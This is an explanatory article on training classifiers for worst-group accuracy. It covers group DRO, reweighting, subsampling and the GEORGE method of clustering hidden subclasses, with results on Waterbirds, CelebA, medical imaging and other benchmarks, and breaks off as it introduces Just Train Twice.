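# Training classifiers on automatically inferred groups

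## Worst-group accuracy and training with true group labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of bird or online comments into toxic and harmless ones. Developers normally train it to make few errors on average and judge it by its average accuracy on held-out test data. A classifier with high average accuracy can still fail badly on a small part of the data, because a few rare examples barely affect the average. Developers who know which part that is and have marked its training examples can train a classifier that does much better on it. But marking examples is expensive, and often nobody knows beforehand where the model will fail. Several research teams have therefore proposed methods that find such parts automatically and train a second model to do better on them. The natural comparison for these methods is training on true group labels,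 which are annotations that people made or that follow from how someone built the dataset.

### How a high average hides a failure

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cropped birds out of existing photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The background is therefore a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

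A group is a subset of the data whose accuracy is measured separately, usually one class combined with one value of another attribute. For example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. The group sizes below come from *ExMap* (2024), which infers groups from heatmaps that explain a model's predictions. The accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) and are for an image network trained in the ordinary way.

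| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Weighting the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training data gives an average of 97.3%, but the model misclassifies more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land. If it misclassified all of them, the average would fall by less than one percentage point.

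Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that is large when the model with parameters $\theta$ gives the correct class a low probability, ERM looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

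The 56 waterbirds on land supply 56 of the 4,795 terms in this sum, so a model that relies on the background pays little for its errors on them. Worst-group accuracy makes the failure visible. It is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate,

$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_{g} \; \Pr\left[f_\theta(x) = y \mid g\right],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the class that the model predicts and $g$ runs over the groups. For the model in the table it is 72.6%.

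Most of this research uses three other benchmarks alongside Waterbirds. CelebA has 162,770 training images, all celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from other colours. The spurious attribute is gender. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that 24% of the women and 2% of the men were blond, which makes blond men the smallest group, with 1,387 images.

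MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never" or "nothing". Contradictions make up 76% of the training pairs with such a word and 30% of the pairs without one.

In CivilComments, the classifier must label comments from online forums as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. Crossing eight identities with the two labels gives sixteen groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

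### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to change what training minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the group label of example $i$ and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The sum inside the maximum is an average over one group, so the group's size no longer matters. The objective is called "distributionally robust" because it provides a guarantee when group proportions change. If the test data mix the same groups in an unknown ratio, the expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the highest of them. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low expected loss on every mixture. Training requires group labels, but the model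 receives only the input at test time.

A bare maximum is awkward to minimize in small steps, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. The training algorithm therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group, with the weights adding up to one, and repeats the following loop:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, and an example from that group (in practice the algorithm works on small batches).
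2. Compute the model's loss on the example and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \cdot \text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, with the length of the step multiplied by $q_g$.

For example, suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 2.0, and $\eta_q = 0.1$. After one update for each group, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses stayed the same for ten such rounds, the second group would hold 86% of the weight, and its examples would dominate the gradient steps. In reality, its loss falls as the model improves on it, and the weights settle. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each iteration, was unstable under some settings. Their version's training time differs from ERM's by less than 5%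 for the same number of passes through the data.

With a large neural network, though, the new objective can achieve very little, because the network has enough parameters to fit every training example, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to zero, and a solution that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The network still fails on new images from the rare groups, because it fits the rare training examples through details that do not carry over. Group DRO can help only if the network cannot fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues limited the fit in two ways. They used a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which keeps the parameters small, raising its coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. They also tried early stopping, which ends training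 after a few passes through the data, or after a single pass for the two image datasets. Their worst-group test accuracies were as follows.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM / group DRO | CelebA: ERM / group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
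| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO has about the same worst-group accuracy as ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. Waterbirds is a partial exception, with a gain of 17 points. Regularization alone lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets, because when the network can no longer fit all the training data, minimizing the average loss favors the larger groups over the small one. Early stopping helped the language model trained on MultiNLI, but the stronger regularization penalty did not.

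Even a regularized model overfits small groups more than large ones. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds model, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. Training then pushes the loss of small groups lower than that of large ones. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

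### Reweighting and subsampling

Two simpler methods use the same labels. Reweighting minimizes the average loss, as ERM does, but divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so every group contributes equally. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images out of 4,795.

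Unlike group DRO, reweighting sets each group's weight by its size alone, regardless of how hard the group is to classify. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, its worst-group accuracy was within six points of group DRO's on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ERM at 66.4% and far below group DRO at 77.7%, and the rare group appears to have received too much weight at the expense of the others. The same paper proves that some fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution when the loss is convex in the parameters. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the paper gives a nonconvex counterexample in which no fixed weights lead to that solution.

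Reweighting also works poorly when networks fit all their training data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The wide networks fitted the training set perfectly and had lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%.

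Their explanation is based on how many examples a network has to memorize. A network that classifies Waterbirds by background must memorize the 240 training images in which bird and background disagree. One that classifies by the bird itself must memorize the birds that are hard to recognize, and there may well be more than 240 of those. If training tends towards solutions that require less memorizing, it will tend towards the background. Giving the 240 exceptions larger weights does not change how many there are, but subsampling to four groups of 56 makes the background wrong for half of the images, so relying on it no longer reduces memorizing. In the same paper's simulations, large models no longer did worse on the worst group when the groups were of equal size, which fits this explanation. On real images, a large model that saw less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model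 that saw all of it.

Idrissi and colleagues later compared the methods on all four benchmarks, running 50 random settings per method and dataset five times each. The table shows mean worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting by group | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
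| Subsampling by group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

MultiNLI was the only dataset where group DRO differed from the two balancing methods by more than chance would explain. Subsampling trained about seven times faster than group DRO, and its results held up over long training runs, while reweighting's results depended on stopping training at the right time. Subsampling is a sensible first method to try when true group labels are already available.

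### Inferred groups in place of true ones

All of these methods need a group label for every training example. Labeling CivilComments, for example, requires checking each comment for mentions of eight kinds of identity. When labels are missing, an algorithm can infer the groups, and most methods that do this use the same two stages.

Methods that infer groups first train a model without group labels, usually by ERM, and use what it has learned to divide the training set. A model with limited capacity tends to rely on an easily learned spurious attribute, so the examples it misclassifies are often those where the attribute and label disagree. Its internal features may also separate the groups. These methods then train a new model on the inferred groups, using group DRO, reweighting or a related method. Just Train Twice, for instance, upweights the examples that the first model misclassified.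 GEORGE uses clusters within each class as groups to address hidden stratification, the presence of unlabelled subclasses on which a model does badly.

Inferred groups will rarely match the true ones exactly, so it matters how group DRO performs when the groups are somewhat wrong. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA. They withheld the gender label and gave the algorithm a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses and smiling. They combined these five attributes with hair colour to form 64 groups. The resulting model reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the true group labels and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty. This is encouraging for inferred groups, but the substitute for gender here was a closely related human annotation, whereas an algorithm that infers groups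 has to find a substitute on its own.

### Levels of label access

Results in this field are comparable only if the methods could use true group labels in the same places. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who benchmarked 20 training methods on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard*, treat the availability of these labels in the training set and in the validation set as separate conditions. The validation set is a smaller body of data on which developers compare settings, such as the strength of the penalty or the number of passes through the data, before the final test. Three levels of label access cover the methods of interest:

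- True group labels in training. Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling work at this level, and they normally use group labels in validation as well.
- True group labels only in validation. The training algorithm never receives them, but the developers choose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Just Train Twice belongs here in its published form.
- True group labels nowhere. The developers must choose settings by some other measure, such as average accuracy or the accuracy on the worst class.

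The test set always needs true group labels, since nobody could otherwise compute worst-group accuracy, and researchers do not count this as access.

A method described as needing "no group labels" often belongs to the middle level, where group labels are used only for validation. Liu and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy falls sharply for several such methods when they are tuned for average accuracy instead. Labeling the validation set takes less work than labeling the training set, since the validation sets of the four benchmarks are two to ten times smaller, but someone still has to know which attribute to annotate.

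Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the Waterbirds validation and test sets evenly between the two backgrounds, to have enough images of the rare groups. A developer who instead set aside a random part of the training data would have very few images of waterbirds on land, so the tuning would be noisier. Waterbirds results at the middle level may therefore overstate somewhat how well a method works.

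### Recovered share

To compare inferred groups with true ones across datasets, it helps to express a method's gain as a fraction of the gain that true labels bring. The recovered share is the method's improvement in worst-group accuracy over ERM, divided by the improvement that group DRO makes with true group labels:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{WGA}_{\text{method}} - \text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}{\text{WGA}_{\text{group DRO}} - \text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}$$

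Suppose worst-group accuracy is 60% with ERM, 90% with group DRO trained on true group labels, and 81% with a method that uses inferred groups. The method gains 21 of the 30 points between ERM and group DRO, so its recovered share is 70%. A share of zero means the method matches ERM, and a negative share means it does worse.

The recovered share is a fraction of group DRO's lead over ERM, so it is less reliable when that lead is small. Liu and colleagues report a lead of 41.7 points on CelebA and 9.8 on MultiNLI, so one point of worst-group accuracy changes the share about four times as much on MultiNLI. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the lead on Waterbirds is 1.6 points, while group DRO's result has a standard deviation of 3.4 points across runs, so a recovered share computed from those numbers would be meaningless.

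The ERM baseline varies between studies. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in the first group DRO experiments, 72.6% in *Just Train Twice* and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues' table, probably in large part because the teams tuned ERM differently and trained it for different lengths of time. All three figures in the formula should therefore come from the same study, or at least from the same training setup.

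Liu and colleagues describe group DRO as an oracle, an upper bound on what methods without training group labels can reach. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and nothing in the comparisons above comes close to group DRO on MultiNLI, but it is not a strict limit. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss on the training set, and when that group has only 56 images, as in Waterbirds, the test result can fall well short. The size adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost six points with no new labels, so plain group DRO had not made full use of the labels it had. In Idrissi and colleagues' runs, subsampling by group beat group DRO by two points on Waterbirds, and both balancing methods beat it by about two points on CivilComments. Those margins are within the noise, but they are hard to reconcile with a firm upper bound.

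The true group labels used in training may also not match the groups used in testing. Group DRO cannot handle the overlapping groups of CivilComments directly, so Liu and colleagues used it to train a model on four coarse groups (toxic or not, any identity mentioned or none) and tested the model on the sixteen fine ones. A different division of the training data could in principle give higher worst-group accuracy on those sixteen.

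Other kinds of methods can also outperform group DRO. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO's gains were relatively stable across datasets, but that corrections based on explanations of the model's predictions raised worst-group accuracy substantially more on average. A recovered share above 100% is therefore possible and does not necessarily indicate a mistake in the experiment.

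## GEORGE: clusters inside each class used as groups

GEORGE first trains a network in the ordinary way. It then splits each class into clusters of images for which the network has learned similar features, and runs group DRO on the clusters as if they were true groups. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for datasets in which one class covers several kinds of case and nobody has recorded which is which. This is common in medical imaging, where the problem was named.

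### Hidden stratification

A "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. A model can do badly on one of these subclasses without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

Their clearest example concerns pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing an existing classifier's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, which makes them a spurious attribute. The usual score for such classifiers is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It was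 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Untreated pneumothorax is the life-threatening kind, so the model was weakest on the patients who most needed the diagnosis.

Sohoni and colleagues studied a similar case, the ISIC collection of skin lesion photographs, where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Of the benign images, 48% show a brightly coloured patch next to the lesion, and these all come from a single source. A classifier can label them benign without examining the lesion. ERM reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the whole test set, 0.922 when the benign images were limited to those without a patch, and 0.875 when they were limited to lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose.

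People can find such subclasses by listing them in advance and labelling the test set with them, or by having an expert review the errors. Listing misses any subclass that nobody thinks of, and an expert can overlook a pattern. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures often do not correspond to the metadata developers have, so existing records do not always help either.

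Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried an automatic search. They applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the network's features for the test images of one class, and compared a cluster with many errors to a cluster with few. For pneumothorax, a chest drain appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the same procedure found almost no difference in metal hardware, which appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. GEORGE refines the clustering and adds a second stage of training.

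### Imbalance and inherent hardness

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model does badly on a group. The first is imbalance: the group is rare, so ERM gains little by getting it right. The other is inherent hardness, which they define as the lowest worst-group error that any available model can reach:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{g} \; \Pr\left[f(x) \neq y \mid g\right]$$

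Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the chosen kind of network can represent. If some benign lesions look just like malignant ones, this minimum is above zero, and no change to the training objective will bring the error below it. To lower the minimum, a developer would need a more expressive model or more informative inputs.

A small example from the paper shows that imbalance alone can ruin worst-group accuracy. Each input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The positive class has a large group centred at (4, 4) and a small one centred at (−4, 2). The negative class is its mirror image, with a large group at (−4, −4) and a small one at (4, −2). A straight line separates the classes, and none of the groups is hard to classify. As the small groups become rarer, ERM approaches the rule "positive if $x_1 + x_2 > 0$", which works very well for the large groups. The centre of the large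 positive group scores 8 under this rule, but the centre of the small positive group scores −2 and is misclassified. Group DRO instead approaches the rule "positive if $-x_1 + 4x_2 > 0$", which gives both positive centres a score of 12. Sohoni and colleagues prove that, as the small groups shrink and every group becomes more compact, ERM's worst-group accuracy goes to zero while group DRO's goes to 100%.

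### Why an accuracy gap shows up in the features

Group DRO can correct imbalance only if the groups are given. The reason to look for them in the features is that a network's last layer computes the prediction only from the activations of the layer before it, the penultimate layer. If two groups of the same class had the same distribution of penultimate features, the model would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore implies a difference in features, and a larger accuracy gap implies a larger difference in features.

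Dividing a class into correctly classified and misclassified examples is crude, but it can reveal a lot about group membership. If a class consists of two equally large groups, and the model classifies 90% of one and 60% of the other correctly, the easier group supplies 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% of the correctly classified examples, and the harder group supplies 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of the misclassified ones.

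It works less well when the harder group is rare. At the accuracies Liu and colleagues measured for ERM on Waterbirds, the model would misclassify about 39 of the 1,057 training images of waterbirds on water and 15 of the 56 on land. The rare group would make up 28% of the misclassified waterbirds, well above its 5% share of the class, but most of those images would still belong to the other group.

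The argument also does not guarantee that a clustering algorithm will separate the groups. It shows only that the groups differ in the features that affect the prediction, and examples that fail for unrelated reasons may have similar values of those features. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the related objection that training pushes deep networks to ignore nuisance variables, such as how a scanner acquired an image. If such a variable causes the failure, the features may contain little information about it.

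### The procedure step by step

GEORGE goes from class labels to a retrained classifier in seven steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary class labels.
2. Run every training image through the network and record its penultimate features.
3. Reduce the features to one or two dimensions. One option is UMAP, an algorithm that maps points into fewer dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. The other is the "loss component", a single number that measures how far an image lies on the right or wrong side of the decision boundary.
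4. Within each class, divide the images into between 2 and 10 clusters by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and keep the number of clusters with the best silhouette score.
5. Split each cluster into five smaller ones. Keep a smaller cluster as a separate group if its silhouette score beats the score that the same images had before the split and if it is not too small. GEORGE skips this step when the features have only one dimension.
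6. Train a new network of the same architecture with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.
7. Assign the validation images to the same clusters, and keep the checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training) with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster.

The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its cluster. If $a$ is the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is

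$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 for a point deep inside a compact, isolated cluster and negative for a point nearer to another cluster. It requires no group labels, so GEORGE can use it to choose the number of clusters and the dimensionality reduction method.

Sohoni and colleagues added the splitting in step 5 because standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and the small clusters are often the rare groups that the model gets wrong. Too many clusters also lower worst-group accuracy. They tested this on U-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 95% of the 8s removed, where the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100.

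On Waterbirds and CelebA, the loss component had a better silhouette score than UMAP, so GEORGE grouped the images in each class by how badly the first network did on them. This is close to what Just Train Twice does with misclassified examples. Sohoni and colleagues call picking out misclassified images a crude but effective heuristic for very imbalanced datasets. The experiments used two-dimensional feature maps, as the method's general description suggests, only on U-MNIST and ISIC.

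GEORGE doesn't need true group labels for training or validation, because the clusters replace them in both. Waterbirds and CelebA are a small exception, since the second network's learning rate, $\ell_2$ penalty and size adjustment come from Sagawa and colleagues, who had used those settings to train with true group labels. A developer with a new dataset wouldn't have such settings to reuse.

The whole procedure takes two to three times as long as ERM. On CelebA, the first training run took 177 minutes, the clustering 17 and the second run 179.

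### A guarantee for Gaussian groups

Sohoni and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions, inferred groups can be as good as true ones in the long run. The proof does not require anyone to know which group a particular example belongs to. It needs only each group's average loss, which one can estimate by weighting every example in class $y$ by

$$w(x, g) = \frac{p(x \mid g)}{p(x \mid y)},$$

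that is, by how much more common such an example is in group $g$ than in the class as a whole. The weighted average of the losses is an unbiased estimate of the group's loss. In practice, the two densities are unknown, and an algorithm for fitting mixtures of Gaussians has to estimate them from the data. Call the resulting estimate of the group's loss $\hat{R}_g$.

Theorem 1 assumes that every group follows its own distinct Gaussian distribution in a feature space to which the method has access. It also assumes that the loss and the model are Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of their inputs, and that the model's parameters are bounded. Let $\hat{f}$ be the model that minimizes the largest $\hat{R}_g$, and let $R_{\text{worst}}(f)$ be the true loss of model $f$ on its worst group. Then, with high probability,

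$$R_{\text{worst}}(\hat{f}) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R_{\text{worst}}(f) \;\leq\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{1/n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The shortfall shrinks at the same rate as it would with true group labels.

The rate is of little use for a dataset the size of Waterbirds. One step of the proof multiplies the error in the estimated densities by $3M/\pi_{\min}$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\pi_{\min}$ is the estimated share of the smallest group. For a group with 1.2% of the data, like the waterbirds on land, that factor is $250M$. The mixture-fitting algorithm must also be given the true number of groups. The theorem applies only to a version of GEORGE with "soft" groups, in which an example can belong partly to several clusters. Soft groups did worse in preliminary experiments, so all the published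 results use hard assignments.

### Results on four datasets

The table gives mean test results on the worst group, over ten runs per method (five for CelebA). The ISIC rows show AUROC.

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO, true labels | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% | 47% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% | 62% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 27% |
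| ISIC, benign without patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 | – |
| ISIC, benign with biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 | – |

The highest recovered share, on U-MNIST, is also the least certain, because group DRO leads ERM by only 2.9 points there and the 95% confidence intervals for ERM and GEORGE are ±0.6 points each. The low share on CelebA is more certain. Sohoni and colleagues reported somewhat different CelebA results in the conference version of the paper (41.1%, 52.4% and 85.9%), but these also give a low share, 25%. On ISIC, group DRO has no meaningful lead over ERM, so the recovered share is effectively undefined.

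Sohoni and colleagues report that GEORGE cuts worst-group error by 22% on average, and group DRO with true labels cuts it by 51%. These figures match the mean of the relative cuts on the four datasets if ISIC is included with its biopsy cases, where neither method reduces worst-group error. Without ISIC, the averages would be 29% and 68%. Either way, GEORGE removes a little over two-fifths as much error as group DRO. GEORGE lowers average accuracy only slightly. On Waterbirds, it fell from 97.3% to 95.7%, compared with 92.7% for group DRO.

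The choice of checkpoint made a large difference on Waterbirds. By default, Sohoni and colleagues weighted the validation images so that rare groups counted only as much as they do in training. The paper's headline gain of "up to 22 percentage points" comes from dropping these weights, so that the many extra images of rare groups in the Waterbirds validation set counted in full. GEORGE then reached 83.3%, while ERM reached 60.7%. Choosing the checkpoint by true worst-group accuracy gave almost the same result for GEORGE, 83.8%, but raised ERM to 68.8%. On CelebA, using true group labels in validation raised GEORGE only from 53.7% to 54.9%, because the problem there lies in the training groups.

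Two control experiments also make the CelebA gain look less impressive. The team ran group DRO with the two classes as groups, and again with random groups of the same sizes as the true ones. GEORGE did better than these controls overall, but Sohoni and colleagues concede that it performed poorly on CelebA even compared with them. Some of its 13-point gain over ERM there probably doesn't come from the clusters. Only about one celebrity in seven is blond, so just giving the two classes equal weight may help blond men.

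### What the clusters contain

Sohoni and colleagues checked how well the clusters matched the true groups by finding the closest cluster to each group the model did badly on. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that falls in the cluster. The figures are thresholds that the closest cluster exceeded in all runs, except for the 8s (80% of runs) and the biopsy cases (70%).

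| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST, digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| ISIC, benign without patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| ISIC, benign with biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| CelebA, blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

Recall is high nearly everywhere, but precision is often low. On Waterbirds, the cluster closest to waterbirds on land holds about 51 of the 56 images in that group, along with more than 200 waterbirds on water. Group DRO can still use this cluster because waterbirds on land make up 19% of it and only 5% of the class. A model that relies on the background therefore has a higher loss on the cluster than on the rest of the class, and group DRO gives the cluster more weight. On CelebA, the rare group's share rises only from 6% of the class to 14% of the cluster,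 which is a much weaker signal, and recall is lower too.

Some clusters matched groups that nobody had labelled. In 60% of the U-MNIST runs, GEORGE divided the 7s into two styles of handwriting. One of the clusters contained many 7s with a bar through the stem, and accuracy on it was below 90%, lower than on the 8s. GEORGE also found the ISIC biopsy group. In 70% of the runs, it produced a cluster of benign images without a patch, at least 77% of which had needed a biopsy, compared with fewer than 7% in every other cluster. The team then confirmed the pattern using the dataset's records of how doctors had reached each diagnosis.

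A cluster of difficult images may also consist of labelling mistakes, and group DRO would then give the most weight to the wrong labels. Sohoni and colleagues tested this by giving some training images the wrong class. GEORGE still beat ERM, by 3 points on the digits and by 4 points of AUROC on ISIC. In both cases, this held as long as GEORGE discarded very small clusters and each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest group had members. Beyond that limit, a rare group is hard to tell from noise. They did not run the test on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the smallest groups make up 1% and 3% of the data by their count.

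### Better features for CelebA

Sohoni and colleagues got a much better result on CelebA when they clustered BiT embeddings instead of the ERM model's features. BiT embeddings are the penultimate features of a network that other researchers had trained on a huge, general collection of images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, which is 96% of the gain that group DRO makes with true labels. The clusters of non-blond people now separated men from women with about 95% accuracy, and the best cluster for blond men had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.68.

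A plausible explanation is that the ERM model had learned to recognize hair colour, while the general network had learned to describe faces, including their apparent gender. High precision on the rare group may not be necessary, though. In the conference version, the BiT cluster for blond men had a precision of only 0.15, yet worst-group accuracy reached 86.0%, about the same as with true labels.

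On the other three datasets, BiT embeddings did worse than the ERM features. On the digits, for instance, the 8s never formed their own cluster. Features from task-specific training can also fail, depending on the architecture. On U-MNIST, a small convolutional network clearly separated the digits within a class, but a fully connected network did not.

A developer without group labels would therefore need some way to choose between sets of features. GEORGE's automatic selection uses the silhouette score, which was lower for BiT embeddings than for ERM features on every dataset, so it would have wrongly rejected BiT on CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that a small validation set with true group labels could settle the choice. The 87.3% is best read as a result that depends on having such labels, since without them a developer could not have known to use BiT on CelebA and ERM features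 elsewhere.

### Why ISIC shows no gain

The clusters match the relevant groups better on ISIC than on any other dataset, but training on them does not help. True group labels do not help either. On the images without a patch, group DRO with the true patch labels reached 0.923, against 0.922 for ERM. Its objective was to lower the training loss on those images, but it did not lower it by much.

Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these cases are inherently hard, perhaps because the network lacks the capacity for them. The group sizes support this explanation. About half of the benign images have no patch and about a quarter needed a biopsy, so these images already carry substantial weight in the average loss that ERM minimizes. Doctors also needed a biopsy to be sure of the hardest ones. The conference version reported a small gain on the biopsy cases, from 0.872 to 0.881, but the confidence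 intervals overlapped, and in the later results the difference is 0.001.

Finding the clusters is still useful. A hospital that judged the ERM model by its overall AUROC of 0.957 would overestimate its performance on lesions without a patch, and even more so on those that doctors find difficult. The hospital could allow for this when setting the score above which a lesion counts as suspicious.

### Measuring a failure with clusters

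GEORGE also assigns validation and test images to clusters, so a developer can estimate worst-group accuracy by measuring accuracy on the worst cluster. Sohoni and colleagues compared the two accuracies before and after retraining.

| Dataset | ERM: average | ERM: worst cluster | ERM: true worst group | GEORGE: worst cluster | GEORGE: true worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% | 78.3% | 76.2% |
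| U-MNIST | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% | 70.8% | 53.7% |
| ISIC (biopsy cases) | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.897 | 0.876 |

On Waterbirds, the ERM model scores 20.5 points below its average on the worst cluster and 34 points below it on the true worst group. The clusters therefore show a large gap but understate it by 13.5 points. On CelebA they understate it by 16.4 points. On U-MNIST, however, the worst cluster scores lower than any single digit, because the model does worse on crossed 7s than on 8s, and the official groups do not separate crossed 7s from other 7s.

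The understatement follows from low precision. If 15% of a cluster belongs to the failing group, and the model correctly classifies 76% of those images and 97% of the others, accuracy on the cluster is about 94%. Something like this happened in the conference version, where the retrained Waterbirds model had a worst-cluster accuracy of 93.5% and a true worst-group accuracy of 76.2%. Without the weights that made rare birds count less, the two figures were within two points, but a random validation sample would contain few rare birds.

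Sohoni and colleagues also propose estimating how much retraining improved the model by comparing worst-cluster accuracy before and after. This works well on CelebA, where the worst cluster gained 14.1 points and the true worst group gained 13.4. On Waterbirds, the worst cluster gained only 1.5 points while the true worst group gained 12.9, so a developer who relied on the clusters alone would have concluded that retraining had hardly helped.

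## Just Train Twice: misclassified examples given more weight

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published a year after GEORGE, trains a network briefly, collects the training examples that the network misclassifies, and trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. It does not cluster the examples or infer which group each one belongs to. It relies only on the failing groups being more common among the errors than in the data as a whole.

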